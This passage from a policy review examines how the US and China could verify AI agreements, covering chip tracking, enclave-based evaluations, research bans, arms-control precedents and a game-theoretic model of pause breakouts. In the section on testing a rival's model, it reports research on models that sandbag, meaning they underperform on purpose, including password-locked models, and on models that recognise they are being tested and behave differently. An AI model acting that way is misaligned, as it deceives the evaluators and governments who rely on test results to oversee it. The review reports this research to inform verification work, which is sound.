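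**Re-running a sample.** Inspectors can repeat a sample of the operator's declared work on other machines and check whether the results match. A small mismatch used to be inconclusive because chips round numbers in slightly different ways. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that inference on Nvidia hardware can be reproduced exactly, without slowing it down, if the operator records a few technical details and avoids one type of operation.

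The sample can be small. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, the probability that *k* random samples include at least one false record is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, however many records there are. An operator who ran 10^24 FLOP of secret training on the 10,000 chips and recorded the time as inference would have to falsify about 0.8 percent of the year's records. Around 375 samples would give a 95 percent chance of drawing a false one. If the operator divided the training among 100 data centres of the same size, inspectors would need about 37,500 samples in all. The work requires tens to hundreds of ordinary processors running continuously. Sampling can expose false records but not work that the operator left out of the records, so inspectors would also need the power readings to tell how busy the chips had been.

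Whoever repeats a computation has to have the model. The Oxford report proposes a neutral data centre that the two countries would build and guard together. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (Cankaya, 2026) proposes that each side supply its own computers, that the two sets of results be compared, and that what leaves the room be strictly controlled. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* defends that design, arguing that redundant calculation and physical monitoring can replace trust in any one processor. If so, the parties could avoid one of the hardest problems in the older plans, agreeing on a chip that neither could have sabotaged.

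### Where the main studies agree, and how long the work would take

Three long studies cover most of this subject. The MIRI review came out in November 2024. The Oxford report and the study by Baker and colleagues, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, came out in July 2025.

The Oxford report assumes, pessimistically, that distributed training will lose little efficiency, that algorithms may improve quickly, that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might have to govern even that work. It still finds that governments could verify many agreements without speculative technology, and could verify rules for data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Verification looks much less promising for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, which present both technical and political obstacles. The report also finds that research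 and policy work now could make later agreements cheaper and less threatening to security.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of checks: features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews, and national intelligence. They think each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance largely on its own, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Their paper covers uses of thousands of chips over several months, so it supports a limit near 10^26 FLOP more directly than the MIRI draft's 16-chip threshold.

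| | MIRI review | Harack and colleagues | Baker and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Available now or soon | Physical inspections and cameras | Checks on pooled resources; some existing chip features | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence |
| Devices outside the chip | Under two years to design and test one type of monitoring processor | Perhaps several months with a focused effort | Possible, but open to evasion until research advances |
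| New features in chips | Years of research for most advanced methods | Several years to reach enough chips | Possible, but open to evasion until research advances |

All three recommend combining several methods and say that much of the technology still needs work. Their agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because the field is small. Miles Brundage co-wrote both the Oxford report and the six-layers paper, and Aaron Scher, who wrote the MIRI review with Lisa Thiergart, also contributed to the Oxford report.

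The two reports differ on what governments could do immediately. The MIRI review says many agreements could feasibly be verified even if the need arose very soon. The Oxford report says rules on computation in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after five years of serious effort. The MIRI review assumes strong political will and says inspectors with enough access can often make up for missing technology, whereas the Oxford report assumes governments will insist on protecting their secrets. A government worried enough to open its data centres could therefore start with inspectors and cameras, while a moderately worried one would want to wait for devices that reveal less. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, still emphasises tools that would let states and companies keep their secrets.

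Engineers began to build some of these tools in 2026. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes a pilot system that combines network taps with re-running on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The start-up Lucid Computing has fitted instruments to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team tries to defeat those instruments. The team controls the test plan and publishes its failures and successes, which should make the results more useful than a company's own demonstration. Amodo and Lucid both stand to gain from demand for verification, and the tests involve only a few racks, far fewer than in a data centre with 100,000 chips.

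Chinese researchers have also taken part in the discussion. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 2026) examines how the two countries could turn general goals into claims that each could check, and research that both sides would trust. It divides the methods into those that rely on oversight, proof and infrastructure, and notes that their maturity varies. Joint research has a practical advantage over separate national programmes because neither government is likely to accept a monitoring device it had no part in designing.

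### Objections and replies

Better algorithms are the most serious threat to limits on compute. If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as the MIRI draft assumes, a task that takes 16 chips five years now would take them about 67 days after three years of progress. Governments could keep lowering the limits, but they would then have to find ever smaller clusters. Koopmanschap and Barten reply that a falling limit does not affect the other tasks in the same way, because a chip that inspectors have followed since it left the factory, or have found and placed under guard, stays under control whatever the limit is. This is a strong reason to start counting chips early, while a dangerous run still needs thousands of them. The reply does not cover unregistered chips, or powerful gaming processors, which Harack and colleagues describe as nearly as capable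 as specialised AI chips.

Another objection is that the chips that answer users' questions can also train models, so countries that want to keep using AI will keep large numbers of chips that could be used to break the agreement. Slow connections are one possible approach. MIRI also suggests designing chips that can only do inference, and says that today's specialised inference chips would not be enough because a determined state might find a way to train on them. Neither approach deals well with post-training. In reinforcement learning, the model generates many answers for the training system to grade, and generating them is inference. MIRI's review is mainly about pre-training, and MIRI accepts that agreements may later have to cover post-training and inference too.

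Finally, the hardware's security may fail. States have skilled engineers and physical control of the chips on their territory, and AI models are becoming better at finding flaws in computer systems. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced weaknesses in widely used cryptography, which shows that even trusted protections can have undiscovered faults. Baker and colleagues propose redundancy, since a flaw in a chip's security does not change a power reading or stop an employee from speaking up. Manufacturers can also make devices outside the chip with older, simpler technology, which both countries could inspect or produce together.

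If inspectors still could not tell what a group of chips was doing, Koopmanschap and Barten propose that the operator switch them off, with continuous checks that they stayed off. Confirming that a machine has no power is far easier than confirming what it has computed. But people and businesses would lose the services those chips provided. That loss would be serious for a government, so it would have a reason to help inspectors find out what its data centres were doing.

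## Checking what a model can do and what researchers are doing

The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty required the United States and the Soviet Union to scrap their land-based intermediate-range missiles. It banned the Soviet SS-20, which carried three warheads, but not the SS-25, a longer-range missile with one. The Soviet Union planned to convert some SS-20 bases to SS-25 bases, and American negotiators feared that a sealed SS-25 canister could hide an SS-20.

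Inspectors solved the problem with a neutron detector. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections with Radiation Detection Equipment*, three warheads gave off a different pattern of neutrons than one did, and inspectors could measure the pattern from outside the canister. In 1989 an American team took reference readings at a base of each type, and its Soviet escorts confirmed them. At later inspections, a canister passed if its reading was within 50 percent of the reference. Otherwise, the Soviet side had to open it. Inspectors could also pick one canister at random and look inside.

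The reading provided the information needed to verify the treaty and revealed little else. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) compares this case with AI and finds no equivalent measurement. Two models' weight files can be the same size even if only one of the models can break into a company network. Interpretability researchers try to work out what a model will do from its internal workings, but the UN Scientific Advisory Board considers their methods inadequate for proving anything to another party. Even developers cannot directly verify many properties of their own models.

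*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) connects the difficulty of checking models and research with the popularity of chip controls, which would serve the same role as controls on fissile material in nuclear agreements. But counting chips cannot enforce a rule about what models can do or what researchers may study.

### Testing a rival's model

An inspector has to run a model to find out what it can do. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, the main difficulties are testing the correct model, protecting both sides' secrets, and making the tests effective.

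A developer could submit a weaker model for testing than the one it uses. Inspectors could detect this by recording a hash of the weights during the test and comparing it with a hash of the weights in use. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes secure devices that would work alongside AI chips and could prove a test ran on the right model without revealing the model's details. The devices could also prove that a developer ran particular tests at regular intervals during training. But matching hashes show only that the weights are the same. A model can do more with better tools or more computation for its reasoning, so inspectors would have to record those too. Their records still would not reveal a stronger model that the developer never declared.

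The secrets are a problem because each side has something the other could misuse. An inspector with the weights could copy the model, and a developer with the questions could train its model to fail them on purpose. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes how confidential computing can keep both secret by running the test in an enclave, a protected area of a chip. In November 2026 Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, reported the first such test of one organisation's proprietary model on another's private questions. It works as follows:

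1. One party starts an enclave, which encrypts everything in its memory with a key that the computer's owner cannot read.
2. The chip produces a signed hash of the software it is running, using secret numbers that the manufacturer built into it. Both parties check this before they send anything.
3. The developer uploads the weights and the evaluator uploads the questions.
4. Each party reviews the other's code. It may hide parts of its own if they use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
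5. Once both approve, the enclave runs the test, releases the result and shuts down.

The pilot tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on questions from the benchmark organisation MLCommons that no model had ever processed. A second test used private questions from Singapore's AI safety institute. The encryption adds less than 5 percent to the computing required. Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were a bigger obstacle.

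The protection works only if the chip's manufacturer and the computer's owner do not conspire. In the pilot, Google owned the computer and the model, and Google's services checked the record of what the enclave was running. Google also used some proprietary code that the evaluators could not inspect. AVERI, the research institute that ran the MLCommons test, knowingly accepted these limitations, but governments that suspect each other of cheating probably would not. A Chinese inspector would have to trust American chips in an American data centre, perhaps with American intelligence agencies trying to read the questions. The pilot also ran on a single H100, whereas the largest models need many chips working together.

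The two countries could instead use a neutral data centre like the one described earlier. Both would still have to trust the chips, and experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagree about whether hardware could be made secure enough for use between states. The most optimistic expect it to take two years and tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it is impossible.

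Even a perfectly secure test shows only what a model did during the test. A model that succeeds at a task has the ability, but one that fails may lack the ability, may have been given poor instructions, or may have deliberately underperformed, which is called sandbagging. Some researchers have built "password-locked" models, which show their full ability only when the prompt contains a password. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) reports a blinded trial of methods for detecting sandbagging. Earlier work had shown that further training can bring out a locked model's hidden ability, but an inspector would need permission to alter the model as well as question it.

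Models can also recognise that they are being tested and behave differently. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) suggests that some of this recognition may be unavoidable. Many of the dangers that testers look for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably do not yet give to models, so a model given such a task has good reason to suspect a test.

Inspectors could therefore detect a model above an agreed limit but could not certify that a model was below it. The public benchmarks described earlier avoid part of this problem because companies want high scores, but companies would want low scores under a treaty that capped capability.

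Inspectors could more easily check that a developer had followed an agreed procedure, such as running certain tests before releasing a model. The UN board thinks such checks are possible now or soon, and Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, argue that independent auditors could verify constraints on the development process. Stronger conclusions would need more access, as *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) illustrates. Its least demanding audit takes a few weeks and relies mainly on querying the model, while its "treaty-grade" audit is continuous, looks for active deception, and requires a full understanding of the company's systems, hardware and management.

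### Limits on research

Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, examines how governments could check compliance with a research ban like the one in the MIRI draft treaty. The ban would mainly cover work likely to make frontier models more capable, possibly including the design of better AI chips. It could also cover research that would help people evade inspection, such as better methods of distributed training. Scher leaves the exact boundary open, but governments would have to settle it before inspectors could start, because much permitted work on existing models looks similar to banned research.

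Experiments are hard to detect because many are small. Scher cites an estimate that developers needed fewer than eight H100s, or about 10^21 FLOP, for around half of the new methods used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Eight H100s running at 40 percent of top speed would do that much computation in under four days. The MIRI draft would let anyone keep twice as many chips unmonitored and would not require approval for a run of that size.

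Larger experiments are easier to find, and a secret group would probably need to run some. Developers report that many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so without more chips the group could not tell which of its discoveries were valuable. It is not publicly known how much a shortage of chips would hold the group back.

Scher lists 28 possible measures, five of which are not verification in the usual sense. They are meant to deal with secret government projects, known companies, and independent researchers who defy the ban. These are some of the signs that inspectors would look for:

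| What inspectors would examine | How they would do it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Code | An AI system screens all code at declared laboratories and reports possible violations | Inspectors must be sure that it sees everything and that nobody has tricked it |
| Experiments | Software classifies the chips' work by power use and other signals | Research needs so few chips that almost every cluster must be covered |
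| Large training runs | Reviewers look for new methods | Secret data centres escape review |
| Work done by AI models | Software scans prompts and answers for forbidden research | Users and models can disguise the work |
| Staff | Resident auditors, monitored work computers and signed statements from several employees | A disciplined organisation can coordinate its lies |
| Finished models | Repeated tests look for unexplained gains in ability | A gain only shows that inspectors should investigate |

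This has a partial precedent in the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has kept full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Unlike those inspectors, people checking AI research would have to look for ideas that could fit on a page.

Reviewing large training runs is promising because inspectors would not have to find secret research. A group that discovered a better method on a few hidden chips would want to use it on a large cluster, and most large clusters would be monitored. If reviewers allowed only methods that were already known or irrelevant to frontier AI, the group could make little use of its discovery there. A country with a large secret data centre could still use the method, and Scher considers such sites the hardest problem.

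Scher also guesses that making the research illegal would cut worldwide effort to between 1 and 10 percent of its previous level, because most people and investors obey the law. That estimate depends on governments enforcing the law, which a government running its own secret project would not do.

Scher is "uncertain about how easy it will be" to verify the restrictions and sees reasons for both optimism and pessimism. Whistleblower schemes and interviews could start quickly, while many of the checks on chips need years of research. Scher works for MIRI, which wants a halt, so this caution is more persuasive than an opponent's would be. The paper also warns that governments could misuse the same tools for political repression or to suppress legitimate research.

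### Interviews and whistleblowers

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to be the most effective way to find secret projects. An insider can reveal a project that uses too little electricity to be noticed, and can explain its purpose. Scher suggests anonymous channels, asylum for whistleblowers and their families, and rewards modelled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010.

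Insiders have exposed secret weapons programmes, but sometimes only after many years. A defector revealed the scale of the Soviet biological weapons programme to the West about 17 years after the programme began to expand. Iraq hid much of its biological weapons programme from inspectors for years after the 1991 Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected because of a family quarrel. Similar delays would be disastrous for an agreement on AI. Rewards might shorten them, but someone who reports a state project to foreigners risks an espionage charge, a risk that informants to financial regulators don't face.

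Inspectors could interview AI researchers without waiting for them to come forward. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets inspectors question staff at the sites they visit, and probably few enough people can advance frontier AI to make something similar possible. Scher suggests that a researcher's own government could supervise the interview to prevent abuse, though an official's presence could also discourage honest answers. Lie detectors are unlikely to help much, since scientists have not established that they work reliably for screening. The convention also lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any site, which the inspected country cannot refuse, but no member has ever used that power.

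### When AI systems do the research

All of these methods depend on secret research needing people who might talk about it. If AI systems become good enough to replace human experts, a secret project would need little more than chips and a copy of a capable model. It would have far fewer staff who could defect or answer questions, and its operators could run as many copies of the model as their chips allowed.

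Automating research would also help inspectors in one way, because they could read and permanently store everything that AI systems doing research wrote, which would be intolerable if done to human researchers. But this works only on chips that inspectors already monitor.

Governments could try to keep such models from being built or from spreading. Scher's examples include limiting computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and requiring a low score on tests of AI research, though, as described above, a low score cannot prove a lack of ability. Chips could also be made to run only approved models, much as copy protection restricts films and software, but copy protection has a poor record. Keeping the weights secret would help against most criminals, but Scher doubts that company security could stop a determined state. All three measures would work better if adopted before models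 could do the research.

### Why proving compliance can be dangerous

Thorough checks would give foreign inspectors access to a country's best laboratories, their staff and their code. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that rivals seldom agree to limit their weapons mainly because inspectors would also learn things that the other side could use in a war or an arms race. Fear of cheating, the usual explanation, cannot be the whole reason, because a country can prove that it is not cheating by letting inspectors go wherever they like.

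In Coe and Vaynman's formal model, one country might arm and the other monitors it. The monitor detects cheating with probability *τ*, which must be at least *τ*₁ to deter cheating. Greater openness raises *τ* but also exposes more secrets. If *τ* exceeds *τ*₂, the monitoring country does better by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. An agreement that depends on inspection is therefore possible only if *τ*₁ is no greater than *τ*₂. If inspections exposed nothing useful, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat, and detection would never have to be certain.

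Iraq is Coe and Vaynman's clearest example. It had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programmes by 1996, yet it continued to obstruct inspectors. The United States took this as a sign of guilt. But the inspectors wanted to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces and question the office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to overthrow him at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. A common alternative explanation is that Saddam wanted Iran to think he still had the weapons. Coe and Vaynman reject this, citing research that found no evidence for it.

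Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards, but not armies or air forces. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how weak its defences were. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and other factors affected each outcome, but the documents they cite show that officials worried about what inspections would reveal.

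The INF Treaty shows that negotiators can sometimes agree on inspections that protect each side's secrets. The United States first proposed inspecting missile sites at any time and in any place, then realised it could not accept Soviet inspectors in its own most sensitive factories. The final treaty allowed much narrower inspections. At one Soviet missile factory, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the others.

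### Weights, locations and military systems

Coe and Vaynman expect the conflict between openness and security to be worst when the weapon is small, quick to produce or similar to something civilian, because inspectors then have to look more closely. They also expect it to be worse when the weapon is kept near other secrets. They do not discuss AI, but much of AI fits this description.

Inspecting a model is riskier than inspecting a missile, because an inspector who copied the model's weights would have the whole model. Few governments would accept even a small risk of this. Sharing detailed test results could also be dangerous, because a rival that learned which attacks the model can carry out would know which defences to strengthen.

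The location of a data centre is usually less sensitive. Satellites can already find the largest ones, so declaring them reveals little. Details of their power supply, cooling and layout would be more useful to an attacker. Some strategists have proposed that countries sabotage any rival that makes a bid for AI dominance, a policy they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, according to Fujimoto and Benz. A government that expected its rivals to adopt this policy would be unwise to share such details with them.

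Military uses are the hardest to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines the general problem states face in limiting a technology's military uses without losing its civilian benefits. A model that finds faults in bridges may differ only slightly from one that finds targets, and inspectors looking for the targeting model would have to search military bases full of unrelated secrets. Coe and Vaynman point out that the nuclear agreement with Iran avoided this problem by monitoring reactors and enrichment plants closely and leaving military bases alone. A similar AI agreement could still limit the largest training runs, but armies would be free to adapt existing models.

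Openness also affects the two countries unequally. During the Cold War, American officials believed that their society already revealed more than the Soviet Union's did, so they favoured cooperative inspections, which Moscow resisted. The situation is similar now. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent wants more transparency "between the No. 1 and the No. 2 AI powers" (Sedensky, 2026, *U.S. and China propose AI risk notification mechanism ahead of Trump-Xi talks*). A Chinese official could reasonably see this as a request for China to give up more than it received.

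### Ways to reveal less

One reply to Coe and Vaynman is that confidential checks can now show whether a country is complying and reveal almost nothing else. Enclaves are meant to do this for models, as the sensor did for missiles. This is a good answer for narrow tests. It is weaker when a state controls the machine, and it doesn't help with interviews or searches, where inspectors cannot know beforehand what they need to see.

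Another option is to give the access to a third party that reports only violations. Coe and Vaynman agree that this would remove the conflict in principle, but each side would have to believe that the third party was impartial and that the other side's spies had not infiltrated it. The CIA's use of the UN inspections in Iraq makes that harder to believe. Singapore's part in the Google pilot shows that a third country can supply tests without receiving the weights, so it would have less to leak. An AI inspector that both sides trusted could read everything and report only its verdict. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this may be possible if technical progress is favourable. The two countries would also have to agree on who would train the inspector.

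Rivals can also work together only where the risk is low. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers four dangers of joint safety research. Such research could advance AI capabilities everywhere, help the rival more than oneself, expose other national secrets, or let the rival do harm, for example by hiding a flaw in shared software. Bucknall and colleagues judge research on verification methods and work on common protocols to be easier areas for cooperation than shared infrastructure or model evaluations.

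In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, because an accidental Soviet launch would have been a disaster for both. The two countries later worked together on ways to verify limits on nuclear tests. A jointly designed monitor for AI chips could help in the same way. Bucknall and colleagues suggest publishing the design and paying outsiders to find hidden flaws in it.

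Any rule about capability would need evaluations, but these are among the harder areas for countries to cooperate on. Techniques that bring out a model's full ability can also make it more useful, and tests of hacking skill can reveal what a country knows about attack and defence. Countries could start with tests for less sensitive faults, such as false or biased answers, but these would provide little information about the dangers an agreement was meant to prevent. Sharing warnings requires much less disclosure than testing each other's models. Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that experts see room for the two countries to cooperate on cybersecurity and crisis management despite their mistrust.

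Governments can also change their minds about how much openness they can safely allow. Vaynman's later book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that political upheaval at home, such as a change of leader, can make arms control possible, according to New Books Network's *Jane Vaynman, "Enemies in Agreement"* (2026). In the 1980s the Soviet leadership dropped its long opposition to inspections after concluding that its generals were mostly trying to hide waste and incompetence.

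## How much checking an agreement needs

Every inspection reveals something about the side being inspected, so governments will want to do no more checking than they must. Inspections have to make cheating not worth the risk and expose a breakout while the other side can still respond, but they do not have to catch every violation.

### When cheating does not pay

Let *q* be the probability that the other side discovers a breakout in time. A government that weighs the odds will keep an agreement if

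(1 − *q*) × (gain from an undiscovered breakout) < *q* × (loss from a discovered one).

In the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a country got 6 from mutual restraint, 8 from cheating successfully and 4 from a race. Cheating therefore gains a country 2 if it goes undetected and loses it 2 if discovery leads to a race, so inspectors need a better than even chance of detecting cheating to deter it. If success were worth 12, because the lead would be permanent, the gain would be 6 and inspectors would need a 75 percent chance. If the gain stayed at 2 but a country lost 6 when caught, a 25 percent chance would be enough, so harsher penalties can replace some inspection.

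Only a discovery within the response window counts. If discoveries come at random, at an average rate of *m* a month, the probability of one within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*):

| Average time to discovery | Found within 12 months | Within 6 months | Within 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 86% | 63% | 39% |
| 12 months | 63% | 39% | 22% |
| 24 months | 39% | 22% | 12% |

Inspections that take a year on average to find a breakout would deter the first cheat if the window were 12 months, but not if it were six months. The time a government needs to confirm the finding and restart its own work also uses up part of the window.

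### How a follower catches up

Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, calculates how long this window would be if a leading country and a follower agreed to pause frontier AI. Capability runs from 0, when AI can automate machine learning engineering, to 1, when it surpasses human scientists in every field. If *F* is the leader's capability and *B* the follower's, they advance each month by

Leader: φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^½

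Follower: *a* × e^(γ*t*) × φ(*B*)/φ(0) + δ × (*F* − *B*)

*K* is the leader's total compute, and *x* is the share it spends on making models more capable. Four times the compute only doubles the speed because of the square root. The factor φ rises tenfold between 0 and 1, since better models help with research.

The follower's first term is its own research, which starts at speed *a* and grows at rate γ as it gets more compute. Its second term is what it learns or copies from the leader, called diffusion. Diffusion closes a fixed fraction δ of the gap each month, so it adds less as the gap narrows.

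Suppose that the gap is 100 points and the follower has been keeping pace six months behind, at about 16.7 points a month. If 3.4 of those points come from its own research and 13.3 from diffusion, it will not catch a halted leader in six months. Once the gap is down to 50 points, diffusion adds only 6.6 a month, and at 10 points it adds 1.3. If the follower's own research speed stays constant and the gap at the halt is *G*, the catch-up time is

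*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*),

which comes to about 12 months here. In Gan's full version, where research speeds up, diffusion closes 10.6 percent of the gap a month and supplies 81 percent of the follower's initial progress.

The 12 months is partly an assumption. Gan took it from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which puts the American lead over China at four to eight months but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. It gives the longer figure because it attributes much of China's progress to distilling American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered. Gan chose the strength of diffusion to fit both figures, so the 81 percent follows from those estimates and is not a measurement of China.

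The model also shows how slowing down alone can backfire. In a full-speed race, the probability of catastrophe, which Gan defines as a catastrophic failure or a loss of control over AI, is 80 percent. If the leader halts for 12 months while continuing safety research, the probability falls to 29 percent, but by then the follower has caught up. A rule that makes the leader do its research with older models, much like the 60 to 90 day wait that Amodei proposes, raises the probability to 87 percent. The rule delays the leader mostly near the end, when each month is most dangerous, and lets the follower catch up.

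### Why the window shrinks during a pause

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but the follower's stock of chips keeps growing. With compute doubling every six months, a secret programme that starts two years into the pause has 16 times as much compute as one that starts on the first day. Its own research runs four times as fast, and because the gap hasn't changed, it catches up in 5.74 months instead of 12.

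To find out when an agreement stops being worthwhile, Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both pause, 3.2 if it breaks out and the rival does not respond, 1.0 if both race, and 0.6 if it waits while the rival advances. Gan calculates these payoffs from assumed values for survival and strategic control, reduced for the risk of catastrophe and for burdens such as that of pausing. If both pause, survival is worth 1 and half of strategic control is worth 2, for a total of 3. A 10 percent risk of catastrophe and a burden of 0.2 from pausing reduce this to 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.

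A breakout gains 0.7 or loses 1.5, so a 32 percent chance of timely discovery is enough to deter it. At the start of the pause, inspections could take 31 months on average to find a breakout and still meet that standard, but they must get faster as the window closes. Faster inspections cost more. Gan sets the cost to each country at 27 divided by the average number of months to discovery. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will pay for an average below 18 months:

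| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Slowest inspections that deter (average months to discovery) | Payoff from cooperating, after inspection costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 31.3 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 26.8 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 22.5 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 18.5 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 15.0 | 0.70 |

The required average reaches 18 months when the window is 6.89 months long, which happens at month 18.9. After that, inspections could still deter cheating, but both countries would rather race than pay for them. Changing one assumption at a time moves the date:

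| Case | Last month in which cooperation is supportable |
|---|---|
| Base case | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has the leader's compute and relies only on its own research | Never |

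Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, and so more valuable to both sides, without speeding up a side that cheats. The 31.8 in the third case is the month after which Gan's 36-month pause would end before a breakout could succeed, not a date on which cooperation fails. A follower that is still six months behind but has equal compute catches up in 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the base case. If inspections cost half as much, an agreement between such close rivals could at least begin.

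Inspections that only just deter a breakout offer limited protection if one happens anyway. A government that broke out at the start would succeed 68 percent of the time. To have a 90 percent chance of finding a breakout within 12 months, inspections would have to find one in 5.2 months on average, and they would cost each country about three and a half times what it gains from cooperating. Governments that fear a rival's breakout as a mortal danger would probably want a chance of detection closer to 90 percent than to the 32 percent that bare deterrence requires.

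### What the dates rest on

Gan's dates are illustrations, not forecasts. They depend on these assumed inputs:

- The follower is six months behind and needs 12 months to catch a halted leader. At full speed, the leader goes from 0 to 1 in 18 months with a 75 percent risk of catastrophe on its own frontier, which strict safety rules could cut to 40 percent. All of these come from the AI Futures Project's judgements.
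- Compute doubles every six months, and the follower learns about safety half as fast as the leader.
- Gan chose the national payoffs and the cost of inspection, and says that no evidence guides the values placed on survival and control.
- The leader's own breakout becomes decisive after 12 months, however much compute it gains. If that window shrinks too, the base date can fall to month 12.4.
- Every finding is true and public, and the other country restarts at once.

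The payoffs matter most. They are based on a 40 percent risk of catastrophe in a race, while the rest of the model uses 80 percent. When Gan uses 80 percent for the payoffs too, the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a breakout by racing, so its threat to restart is not believable and inspections cannot deter anyone. The threat becomes believable only after 6.1 months of safety research, and cooperation can be sustained from then until month 10.4. A more dangerous race therefore increases an agreement's need for a penalty other than racing.

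Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. But in the same simulation, a leader that waits out the full 36 months while the follower cheats still reaches capability 1 first, at month 39.6. Being overtaken matters only if a temporary lead is useful in itself, for example in a cyberattack.

The safety benefit of a pause is also uncertain. A 24-month mutual pause leaves a 7 percent risk of catastrophe if the first country to finish can end the danger from the other, but a 79 percent risk if the other country continues regardless.

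The direction of the result is more reliable than the dates. As long as both countries stop advancing their AI while their chip stocks keep growing, a later breakout takes less time than an earlier one.

### Plan A

Gan wrote the model partly to test Plan A, a proposal the AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a scenario called *AI 2040*. The group, headed by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, describes it as "a recommendation, not a prediction" in its *AI 2040* announcement. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a race to superintelligence. They let capability rise slowly under a common ceiling, pause at the level of top human experts in 2035, and restart in 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the plan's call for a "verified slowdown".

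Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) proposes that the two governments take joint control of the supply of new chips, trace existing ones through sales records, and move nearly all of them to data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect. The plan estimates that 98.5 percent of existing chips could be found, and that a secret project using the rest would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. *Additional research for Plan A* acknowledges "substantial uncertainty" about secret projects.

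That estimate does not necessarily conflict with Gan's. Gan's follower catches up in a year, although its own research is only what 1.7 percent of the leader's compute would support, but it starts six months behind and learns from the leader as it goes. A secret project under Plan A would have to go well beyond anything the rest of the world had built.

In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Kokotajlo gives Plan A four principles: buy time, make AI research completely transparent, spread AI widely, and keep the deal reversible. Reversibility addresses the problem that Gan models. Kokotajlo expects that if the deal collapsed after years of building data centres, countries would resume the race with ten or even a hundred times as much compute. Plan A would therefore give each side the ability to destroy the data centres built since the deal began, which Plan A calls mutually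 assured compute destruction. If that worked, a cheating country would benefit from the extra chips only until it was caught, and the penalty would stay believable even if racing were too dangerous.

Other parts of Plan A make Gan's problem worse. Transparency and wide access would bring the two countries level by the time of the pause, and an agreement between equals is harder to protect because a breakout puts the cheat ahead at once. How long cooperation lasts then depends on how big a lead has to be to be decisive. If a lead worth six months of full-speed progress is decisive, Gan finds that cooperation is never supportable at the base cost of inspection. If it takes 12 months' worth, cooperation lasts until month 12.4, and if it takes the full 18, until month 22.8. Plan A's pause would last 60 months, so it would need much cheaper inspections than Gan assumes, or destruction that worked.

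Inspections may well be cheaper than in Gan's base case, where they use up 57 percent of the gain from cooperation on the first day. Kokotajlo estimates a few billion dollars for the first equipment, and perhaps another 0.1 to 1 percent on the price of each new data centre. However, Gan counts only money and other resources, and leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. Losing those could hurt a government more than paying for the equipment.

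### What critics say about Plan A

A critical review also called *AI 2040* objects that Plan A describes how governments would see each other's research but not how they would settle disagreements about it. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company finds a promising way for models to keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method, but Chinese regulators do not. The two presidents bargain, threaten and shout until China gives way. A government putting its data centres at a rival's mercy would want to know the procedure for such disputes in advance. One of the plan's authors replied that even muddling through with full transparency would be better than the present race, and invited proposals for something more structured.

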